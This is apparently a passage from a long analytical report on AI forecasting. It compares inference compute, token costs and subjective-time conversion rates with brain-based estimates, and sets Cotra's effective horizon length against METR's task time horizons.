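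The effort setting also had little effect on chain length. On arithmetic, token counts were almost the same at low and high effort. They changed more on the tasks with longer chains, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks. So a hardly changed in this experiment, and the steady correlation is weaker evidence than it would have been if the chains had doubled in length.

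Vankov and colleagues removed the chain of thought altogether. On problems where accuracy stayed about the same, the model did the same work without thinking tokens, so the conversion rate for those problems is zero.

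## The inference cost of a task when the model reasons at length

A forecaster can calculate how much computation a task takes even if no single conversion rate fits every problem. It is the number of tokens the model processes times the FLOP it uses per token, and neither number depends on how many tokens make up a subjective second. Brain-based forecasts instead estimate this by multiplying F, the computation in one subjective second, by the time a person would need for the task. For GPT-5 on ordinary software tasks, that estimate is several times to hundreds of times too high.

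### Two quantities in one price

The shortcut assumes that a model spends one subjective second on a task for every second a person would spend. The full formula has no such assumption:

FLOP per task = F × subjective seconds the model spends on the task

The inference compute for a task is F times the number of subjective seconds. F is the FLOP per token times the conversion rate, and the number of subjective seconds is the number of tokens divided by that rate, so the rate cancels, leaving the FLOP per token times the number of tokens. For example, suppose each token takes 3e11 FLOP. The bug from earlier, which a developer fixes in an hour and a model fixes with 360,000 tokens, then takes the model about 1.1e17 FLOP.

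| Tokens per subjective second | F | Subjective time on the bug | FLOP for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5e12 | 20 hours | 1.1e17 |
| 100 | 3e13 | 1 hour | 1.1e17 |
| 3,333 | 1e15 | 1 minute 48 seconds | 1.1e17 |

The answer is right as long as F and the time come from the same row. The brain-based estimate multiplies an F of 1e15 from the bottom row by the hour from the middle row, which gives 3.6e18 FLOP, about 33 times what the model used.

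This was easier to overlook in 2020, when the length of a model's answer largely determined how much it computed. A developer can now make the same model write ten times as many tokens before it answers, which multiplies the subjective time and the cost by ten but leaves F unchanged.

### The one-hour debugging job

Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-5 on a one-hour debugging task give a fuller version of the example:

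- At the low end, 1e5 tokens times 1e11 FLOP is 1e16 FLOP.
- At the high end, 1e6 tokens times 6e11 FLOP is 6e17 FLOP.
- An hour of the brain's computation, at 1e15 FLOP/s, is 3.6e18 FLOP. At Cotra's 1e16, it is 3.6e19.

The model's price is 6 to 360 times lower than the brain-based price, or 60 to 3,600 times lower using Cotra's figure. If the model only reread some of those tokens, the gap is wider.

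Long reasoning still takes much more compute than a short answer. If the model had written a 500-token fix straight away, it would have used 5e13 to 3e14 FLOP, so working through the problem multiplied the compute by 200 to 2,000. However, the short answer would often have been wrong, and the model would have had to read the code first in either case.

### What the FLOP count leaves out

The usual rule of 2 FLOP per active parameter leaves out *attention*, which compares each new token with all the earlier ones in the *context*, the text the model is working from. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the formula for attention and applies it to Kimi K2.6, which has about 32 billion active parameters. The parameters account for 6.4e10 FLOP per token. On Epoch AI's figures, attention adds roughly 8 million FLOP to each token the model writes for every token already in the context.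 Attention therefore uses about as many FLOP as the parameters at 8,000 tokens of context, and about 16 times as many at 128,000.

OpenAI has not published the design of GPT-5's attention, which may use less compute than Kimi's. If the two were similar, an average context of 50,000 tokens would add 4e11 FLOP to each token written. The debugging job would then take 5e16 to 1e18 FLOP, and the brain-based estimate would be about 4 to 70 times too high instead of 6 to 360.

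However, the speed of writing is often limited by fetching data from memory rather than by arithmetic. For each token a model writes, the chips must fetch the parameters from memory. Kimi's parameters fill 500 gigabytes, which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can fetch in a little under a millisecond. The same fetch can serve hundreds of users, but the chips must also fetch the stored results for each user's earlier text. With 870 users and about 8,500 tokens of context each, Epoch AI's formulas give about 1.3 milliseconds of fetching per token and 0.26 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic units would be idle about 80% of the time.

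Reading a prompt is limited by arithmetic rather than by fetching parameters, because the model can process all the tokens at once and one fetch serves thousands of them. Operators therefore have the chips read one user's prompt while writing another user's answer. Operators can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of writing and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

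In its estimate of digital workers, Epoch AI assumed that chips running models do 5% to 30% of the arithmetic they could. At those rates, a job that uses 6e17 FLOP occupies hardware that could have done 2e18 to 1.2e19 FLOP, and the top of that range is above the brain-based estimate. But a brain-sized model built the same way would also underuse its chips, so low utilisation is no reason to think the gap between the two estimates is smaller. Utilisation matters when a forecaster converts FLOP into chips or dollars.

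Long contexts strain memory even more than arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. Making the input 16 times as long therefore cuts output by a factor of 40, yet a count based on parameters gives the same FLOP per generated token in both cases.

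Agents constantly run into the problem of long contexts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test, replays real coding sessions whose contexts grow turn by turn to more than 100,000 tokens. Even cached results take up memory, and the chips have to fetch them for every new token. For Kimi, they take up about 35 kilobytes per token of context, or 17.5 gigabytes for a context of 500,000 tokens. According to SemiAnalysis, long conversations fill the chips' fast memory and force operators to move some of these results to slower storage.

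FLOP can also mislead forecasters about hardware trends. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated from chip sales and performance data that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Probably no single factor corrects for this, because the balance between arithmetic and memory varies substantially with the kind of agent and the design of the model (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026).

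### How many tokens it takes to match a brain

Ignoring the compute used by attention, a GPT-5-class model uses as much compute as a brain when it processes 1,700 to 10,000 tokens for each second a human would spend on the task. This range was derived earlier from the brain's computing power. For the one-hour bug, it amounts to 6 million to 36 million tokens. Using Cotra's 1e16 instead of the brain figure makes every threshold ten times higher.

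A model could use as much computation as the brain by trying the same problem many times and keeping the best answer. At 360,000 tokens per attempt, this would take 17 to 100 attempts. That many attempts is plausible when a computer can easily check the answers, as it can for many programming and mathematics problems, but would be wasteful for routine debugging.

Heavy users of coding agents come fairly close. Epoch AI cites reports that some engineers at Apple may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which it converts to about 5 million output tokens with Claude Opus 4.7. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 170 per second. The conversion also assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, a fifth of them new to the model. Counting the new ones brings the total to about 1,000 per second. An engineer who got only one ordinary day's work for that money would be near the lower threshold, but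 Apple presumably expects more work than that.

Teams of agents can use far more computation. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by the developer rulestack, describes one request that ran for 23 hours, with 22 long-lived agents using 2.34 billion of the tokens. If every token took as much computation as a GPT-5 token, the request took as much as a brain does in 100 to 600 hours. Most of the tokens were probably reread from a cache, so the figure could easily be ten times lower. Much of a team's work is coordination. *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other*, by the software firm SoluTerminal (2026), reports that messages between agents triggered 57% of the firm's spending in one week in November, while people triggered about 20%.

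The median context for those messages was about 500,000 tokens. With attention like Kimi's, a context that long would add 4e12 FLOP per written token, far more than the parameters need. The threshold would fall to about 220 to 240 tokens per second of human work, within the range of 28 to 280 that GPT-5 used on software tasks. A single agent with a very long context might therefore use as much compute as a brain without writing an unusual amount. This estimate assumes the attention design of one downloadable model, and developers have a strong incentive to find designs that need less compute.

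### What the hour costs in dollars

Epoch AI estimated that the debugging job would cost $1 to $10 at GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Prices per token for the best models have risen since then. Epoch AI's later article lists Kimi K2.6 at $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 at 7.5 times that, or $30. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) prices 300 billion output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at $15 million, or $50 per million.

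| Model | Dollars per million output tokens | Cost of 100,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | $0.40 to $4 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | $1 to $10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 | $3 to $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | $5 to $50 |

At the top of its range, GPT-6 Astra would cost as much as the cheaper engineer. That estimate is probably too high, because the table assumes every model needs as many tokens as GPT-5 did. According to a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a benchmark coding task cost over $4 with GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and under 50 cents with a cheaper agent.

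A job that GPT-5 could already do doesn't require the newest model, so the price of a fixed level of ability is more relevant. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year, based on the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

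Prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. None of the five tests involved debugging, but if the debugging job followed the 13-fold trend from October 2025 to December 2026, its cost would fall from $1–$10 to about 5–50 cents. At the 4.7-fold rate, it would fall to about 16 cents–$1.60. Either way, the job would cost at most a few percent of an engineer's hourly pay.

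Other estimates of the trend vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts it at about 30-fold, and an earlier Epoch AI study found 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the benchmark and the score. Commenters on Roodman and Bye's post added that AI companies may be selling at a loss, which would make the technology look cheaper than it is, and that businesses also have to pay for retries and for people to check the work. Those additional costs probably fall more slowly than the price of tokens.

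Some of the fall in cost comes from models needing fewer tokens. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a second-hand summary of an Epoch AI article, reports that the same score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million tokens at first and 5 million eight months later. The tokens used per second of human work on those problems therefore fell almost ninefold.

### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

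Falling prices for old abilities don't show what a model costs to run at the limit of its ability, where forecasters look for signs of transformative AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to estimate this cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. The chart shows how a model's 50% time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in human working time, rises with the money available for tokens. Ord divided the money by the time horizon to get an hourly rate that he could compare with an engineer's $120 an hour.

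Each model has what Ord calls a sweet spot, where its hourly rate is lowest. These lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Beyond the sweet spot, extra spending buys less and less. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks (about $10 per task) but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks ($240 per task). At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer.

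Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and warns that METR's trend may show what is possible well before it is affordable. He notes that the analysis covers few models, and that METR estimated the prices for o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so the true costs could be several times lower.

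A more serious problem is that the dollar amounts on the chart are per-task spending limits, and most tasks cost less than the limit. Suppose a model fixes most two-hour bugs for $2 each but needs $100 each to solve a few eight-hour problems. Solving those problems raises its time horizon, so the higher horizon appears on the chart only once the limit reaches $100. Dividing $100 by a two-hour horizon gives $50 an hour, although the typical two-hour bug costs $1 an hour.

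In METR's public records of individual runs, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29 at list prices, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Among successful runs, the cost relative to human pay does not rise with task length or from older models to newer ones. Counting only successes may understate the cost of long tasks, since the ones that models finish are probably the cheaper ones. But even with failures included, relative cost shows no upward trend from older to newer models. Ord's figures are a reasonable guide to the budget a model needs to reach its limit, but poor evidence of what a typical task costs.

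Costs could still rise faster than task length on much longer jobs, because the cost of attention, like that of rereading, roughly quadruples when the number of steps doubles. Agents can limit this by summarising their record of the job, but they may lose something they need later.

### A century of thought or 88 hours of it

All the examples so far count total tokens, whether the model wrote them one after another or many agents wrote them at once. The difference matters in the case of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September 2026, a group of 10,000 agents at OpenAI proved that the equations can "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents needed about 88 hours.

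Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, which is 100 years around the clock, or 440 years of full-time employment. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If all 10,000 worked throughout, each wrote an average of 13 million tokens, or 41 a second. That is an ordinary speed for a large model, so the agents must have been writing almost all the time.

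| Basis for the rate | Tokens per subjective second | All 130 billion tokens | One agent's 13 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of language | 3 to 8 | 520 to 1,400 years | 19 to 50 days |
| Human working time, software tasks | 28 to 280 | 15 to 150 years | 13 hours to 5 days |
| The brain's computing power | 1,700 to 10,000 | 5 months to 2.4 years | 20 minutes to 2 hours |

The project's cost depends mainly on the total number of tokens. Ten agents that write a million tokens each cost about as much as one agent that writes ten million, or somewhat less because their contexts are shorter. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, or about $7.40 per agent-hour. This estimate excludes everything the agents read, and OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose price is unknown. However, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*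 (2026) reports that executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The longest chain of steps in which each depends on the last measures the depth of the thinking. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, so they could build on one another's ideas, but an agent can't use another's idea until it is written down. However they passed the work around, the longest chain couldn't exceed what one agent could write in 88 hours, about 13 million tokens at the average speed. If a proof needed 100 million tokens of consecutive steps, adding agents at that speed would not have made it possible to find the proof in the same time.

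Cotra's definition of a subjective second doesn't distinguish repeated work from new work, because it counts only the data processed. If a thousand agents independently try the same approach and fail, they process a thousand times as much data as one agent, but a mathematician would say they had one idea. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the 130 billion tokens was repetition.

Comparing the project with human work doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody knows how long people would have needed. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent almost a year on related problems before their own breakthrough in August, but they also relied heavily on AI, so unaided mathematicians would have taken longer. If the proof would have taken people two years of full-time work, the agents used about 9,000 tokens per human second, close to the most that a brain's computing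 power could generate. If it would have taken a hundred years, they used about 180, which is well within the range for debugging.

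## Effective horizon length, and how it differs from the length of tasks a model can do

H, the effective horizon length in Cotra's training formula, measures how much data it takes, in subjective seconds, to tell whether a small change to a model helped or hurt. Since 2025, forecasters have mostly used "time horizon" to mean the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. The two are easy to confuse because both are lengths of time and tend to be longer for harder problems. But H is a training requirement, while a task time horizon is an ability of the finished model, and a model can have a short H and a long task time horizon.

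### How long the feedback takes

A model that predicts the next token gets about the fastest feedback possible, because the training algorithm immediately compares each prediction with the token that came next. A model that learns a game only from wins and losses gets no score until the game ends. At a reading speed of five tokens a second, an hour of text provides 18,000 scores, while an hour-long game provides one. A developer who makes a small change to the game-playing model therefore has to wait much longer to find out whether it helped.

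H can be shorter or longer than one game. OpenAI's bot for the video game DOTA learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, though a typical game lasts about 20. Cotra expected the horizon for a customer-service model to be well below the length of a call, because much of the training goes into learning to produce sensible English. In a card game with a lot of luck, H can be longer than one game, because the better player often loses and a single result is weak evidence. In a passage quoted by the AI Futures Project, Cotra lists other causes of long horizons, such as sparse or biased scores and rare but very important situations.

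One reader of the draft found the definition confusing because it describes an amount of data but is measured in seconds. The reader supposed that one could convert between them by asking how long a brain would need to process the data, and called this a leap of faith. The unit does work that way. If a model has to read 50 tokens before a change shows up in its scores, and a person reads five tokens a second, H is 10 subjective seconds. But the reader's doubt was reasonable, because H depends on the assumed processing rate. At 93 tokens a second, the rate for inner speech spelled out in full, the same 50 tokens would make H about half a second.

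Readers also disagreed about whether H is a property of a task or of a training run. The distinction hardly matters in Cotra's report, because she imagines a developer training one model for one transformative task. It does matter for a model like GPT-3, which learned only to predict text but could then answer exam questions. Its training had a very short horizon, regardless of how long the horizon would have been for a model trained only on exams.

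### Cotra's three ranges

Cotra divided the possible values of H into three ranges, which she called somewhat arbitrary. Each covers a factor of 1,000.

| Range | H in subjective seconds | Everyday equivalent | Median H | Median training requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1e6 | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 FLOP |
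| Long | 1e6 to 1e9 | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 FLOP |

Within each range, she made every doubling of H equally likely, so the median is the geometric midpoint. For the range from 1 to 1,000 seconds, this is the square root of 1 × 1,000, or about 32 seconds. Her text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but this looks like a slip, because a median of one year requires the range to start at 1e6 seconds.

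The short range starts close to the quickest feedback developers used in 2020, and the long range ends above the time people needed in prehistoric conditions to grow up and have children.

The training requirements in the last column come from full probability distributions for the inputs, so multiplying the median inputs doesn't reproduce them. The lowest, the short-horizon median, is around 100 million times the roughly 1e23 FLOP used to train GPT-3.

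### The case for years of feedback

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how inefficiently AI systems learn. Professional StarCraft or DOTA players typically train for a few years. DeepMind's StarCraft player trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, and OpenAI's DOTA bot trained on 7,000. GPT-3, despite all the text it was trained on, was much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language.

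She thought that a single model could transform the world only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do. A model that replaced workers across much of the economy would have to learn each job while doing it. A model that greatly accelerated research would have to learn an unfamiliar field with little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up with it.

The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, makes the same simple kind of adjustment after every example. People, by contrast, can work out what a piece of information means and change their minds accordingly. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that they would soon design an algorithm that learns as people do. She expected them instead to use gradient descent to search for a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach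 called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

The horizon gets long when a developer has to score such a model, because finding out which of two models learns better requires giving both something new and waiting to see how far they get. Natural selection worked in roughly this way. Animals that learned well left more offspring, but the result took a generation to appear, and over the relevant stretch of evolution an average generation probably lasted several months or years. Cotra used that generation length as the default for H. She took only the feedback time from evolution, not the total computation, which her separate evolution anchor covers.

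She also suggested that training might involve a population of models competing and cooperating in simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Or a model could spend a few subjective years (perhaps a few hours of clock time) trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result.

The argument gives a decent reason to think that learning to learn has a longer horizon than predicting text, but a weaker reason to think that horizon is years long. Generation length depends on how fast animals grow and breed, whereas developers don't have to wait for a model to mature. Cotra's example of learning to learn, a model that picks up unfamiliar video games, had a horizon of one hour. She acknowledged that H could be much lower than the default, and called generation times a "naive" starting point.

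### Averaging a mixture of horizons

Every realistic training run has more than one horizon. A StarCraft player uses reflexes constantly, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. A language model learns grammar from a few neighbouring words, but it needs long stretches of a novel to learn to keep a character consistent.

H is the average over all data points, so a few long ones can dominate it. If 99% of data points last one subjective second and 1% last a subjective year, the average is about 3.7 days.

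Cotra described three views of what the mixture would be:

- **Short feedback dominates.** Predicting what comes next gives a model most of the concepts it needs, and these transfer to longer tasks after very little extra training. H stays short.
- **Long feedback dominates.** Some substantial share of the data, such as 1% or 10%, has to go on long-horizon skills like learning to learn. H is then at least that share of the long horizon. The same view covers data spread evenly over horizons of 1 second, 10 seconds and so on up to 1e9 seconds, which would make H about 3.5 years.
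- **The data thin out as horizons lengthen.** A share q of the data goes on the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder on the next shortest, and so on. This would make sense if short skills partly transfer to longer ones.

For horizons between 1 second and 1e9 seconds, Cotra calculated that the thinning-out view gives 4.4 subjective years when q is 0.2 and 15 subjective minutes when q is 0.8. Both values follow if there are ten horizons, each ten times as long as the one before, and the longest gets all the remaining data. The table adds two more values calculated the same way.

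| q | Share of data points at the longest horizon | Effective horizon length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds |

When q is 0.8, each horizon adds twice as much to the average as the one before, because it has a fifth as many data points but they last ten times as long. Only one data point in two million is at the longest horizon, 32 subjective years, but these points supply more than half of H. Ordinary training runs contain nothing that long, so q is very hard to estimate from them. A forecaster has to guess how much training at that length a transformative model would need, and H ranges from seconds to years depending on the guess.

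Cotra began her investigation leaning towards the view that long feedback dominates, and ended it very uncertain. She thought differing intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's *task time horizon* is the human working time of the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To estimate it, METR runs an AI agent several times on each of its timed tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time:

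success rate = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and the success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β were 1, but only 45 minutes if β were 0.5.

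A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

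In January 2026, one of the original study's main authors clarified that the time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work by itself. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

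The figures have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is well beyond METR's longest tasks, none of which was over 30 hours. In January, METR (2026) had increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

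METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The same article says the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. In March, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in Planned Obsolescence that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

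Time horizons have become difficult to measure. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, and on the older tasks METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The results also depend on which tasks are included. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

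Human working time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

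All these figures are for work that a computer can check. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. As Faisal relays, the real horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were about nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer) and six hours for Google (41 times longer).

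### The same length of time, two different quantities

Suppose two companies each train a model that completes half of all eight-hour programming tasks. One company trains its model on text prediction and short exercises that are scored after a few minutes. The other has its model work through whole eight-hour projects and scores only the finished program. METR would give both models a time horizon of eight hours. In Cotra's formula, the second company's effective horizon length, H, could be a hundred times larger, and so could its training cost, all else being equal.

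A model can also have a long H and still fail at short tasks. One that learns from hour-long games with one score at the end has an H of about an hour, but it may be unable to do any of METR's tasks, or even to fix a bug that takes a programmer five minutes.

METR and Cotra also mean different things by an hour, since METR counts hours of a person's work and Cotra counts hours' worth of data. A reasoning model may process much more or less data on an eight-hour task than a person would in eight hours.

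### Judging Cotra's ranges by METR's results

In 2026, Scott Alexander combined the two ideas when he looked back at Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten. He argued that METR's results ruled out the "seconds" anchor, because models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were moving through the range of hours towards a full day. He also thought "years" was unlikely, because most human projects don't take years, or people can split them into parts that don't.

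His argument against seconds works if the anchor means that a model needs to plan only seconds ahead to be transformative. Models passed that point some time ago, and the world has not changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Alexander describes the anchors as planning horizons, but Cotra's short-horizon anchor is a claim about training. The claim is that feedback that takes seconds is enough to produce a transformative model, if the model is large enough and developers give it enough data points. A model that learned mostly from next-token prediction and then completed day-long tasks would be evidence for that claim.

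Refuting the short-horizon anchor would require someone to use the computation it calls for and get a model that falls short. That probably hasn't happened yet. Six years of growth from GPT-3 at Alexander's rate of 10.7-fold a year gives the equivalent of about 1.5e29 FLOP with 2020 methods, around 70 times less than the median of 1e31. At the same rate, developers would close that gap in under two years. This extrapolation is rough, and the distribution around the median is wide, but it leaves the short-horizon anchor viable.

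There is better evidence that feedback on one token at a time is not enough. Developers added reinforcement learning on whole problems, presumably because next-token prediction alone didn't give them what they wanted. But Cotra's short range extends to 17 minutes, so a training run could include a good deal of feedback on longer problems and still have an average horizon within it.

Alexander's case against years has more support as a claim about work, and Cotra made a similar argument in Planned Obsolescence. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the result of the last. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and teams nearly always split projects that take years of labour. If projects could always be split into separate pieces, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of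 any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that they don't need that understanding might take two months.

However, her 2020 argument for long horizons depended on how long it takes to tell a good learner from a bad one, not on how long projects take. A company could divide all its work into one-week pieces and still need a model that can learn an unfamiliar job, and training that ability might require slow feedback. METR's tasks provide little evidence about this ability because they are self-contained and require no prior knowledge of a project. They test roughly what a new freelancer could do on arrival, not how much an employee improves over a year.

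Alexander then compared the anchors with a guess by the AI Futures Project that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself. He wrote that if the guess was right, all three anchors were off by at least an order of magnitude. This comparison doesn't work, because the guess is about the length of tasks a model can do. A model could reach a three-month task horizon with an H of 30 seconds or of a year, depending on how well skills transfer from short tasks to long ones.

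### Whether short feedback causes short task horizons

The AI Futures Project connects the two quantities more carefully, treating one as a cause of the other. AI systems do well at tasks they can practise an enormous number of times. Developers mostly train them on short tasks because these are easy to grade and cheap to run, so the systems get little practice at long tasks and do badly at them. People practise long tasks throughout their lives, need fewer examples, and start with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. In a footnote, the group acknowledges that Cotra's definition differs from its own, which is closer to Richard Ngo's idea of rating an AI by how long a knowledgeable person would need to match it.

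This plausibly explains why task horizons were short in 2025 and have since grown. METR suggested at the time that the faster growth since 2024 might come from training models as agents and rewarding the outcome, though it could barely distinguish the acceleration from noise. More practice on longer tasks could well raise both H and the task time horizon.

But the explanation gives no way to calculate one from the other. The group guessed that training was maybe 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. If these are shares of the data points, and the three kinds take one second, ten minutes and an hour respectively, H would be about 91 seconds. The group put the horizons of models at the time at 15 to 60 minutes, 10 to 40 times as long. Different assumed lengths would change the ratio, and nothing in the argument suggests that it would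 stay fixed as models improve.

The group's account of long projects gives a reason to expect this to change. People manage a twenty-year project by breaking it into stages, tracking them and revising the plan when something goes wrong. Once a model has learned those skills, going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks may take fewer new abilities than going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks. Its task horizon could then grow very quickly even if feedback in training takes no longer to arrive.

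Task horizons do support one inference about H. If a model reliably completes tasks much longer than any feedback in its training, then feedback as long as the tasks wasn't necessary. For example, a model that did week-long programming tasks after training on nothing longer than an hour would show that an H of one hour or less is enough for that kind of work. If models never managed tasks longer than their training episodes, the reason would be less clear. Longer feedback might be necessary, or the longer tasks might be hard for some other reason, such as the amount a model has to remember. Either way, a forecaster would have to know how long the feedback in training took, which METR's tests of finished models don't measure.

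## What long chains of thought do to horizon-length estimates

For reasoning models, the time until feedback is fairly easy to measure in tokens. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, a program checks the answer, and one reward covers the whole attempt, or *episode*. Converting the episode into subjective seconds is harder, because 10,000 tokens can last anywhere from one second to most of an hour, depending on the conversion rate. The choice of rate often doesn't affect the estimated cost of training, because the rate cancels out if the forecaster uses it consistently.

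### One reward for 10,000 tokens

Ten thousand tokens is a realistic length for a chain of thought. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit for success, puts reasoning episodes at about 500 tokens for school word problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. Tool-using agents routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. They averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns in one setup with real software problems.

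If the only reward comes at the end, the simplest estimate of H is the length of the episode.

| Basis for the rate | Tokens per subjective second | H for 10,000 tokens | H for 131,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, near the speed of conversation | 3.2 | 52 minutes | 11 hours |
| Inner speech, as reported | 8.4 | 20 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Human working time, software tasks | 28 to 280 | 36 seconds to 6 minutes | 8 to 78 minutes |
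| The brain's computing power | 1,700 to 10,000 | 1 to 6 seconds | 13 to 77 seconds |

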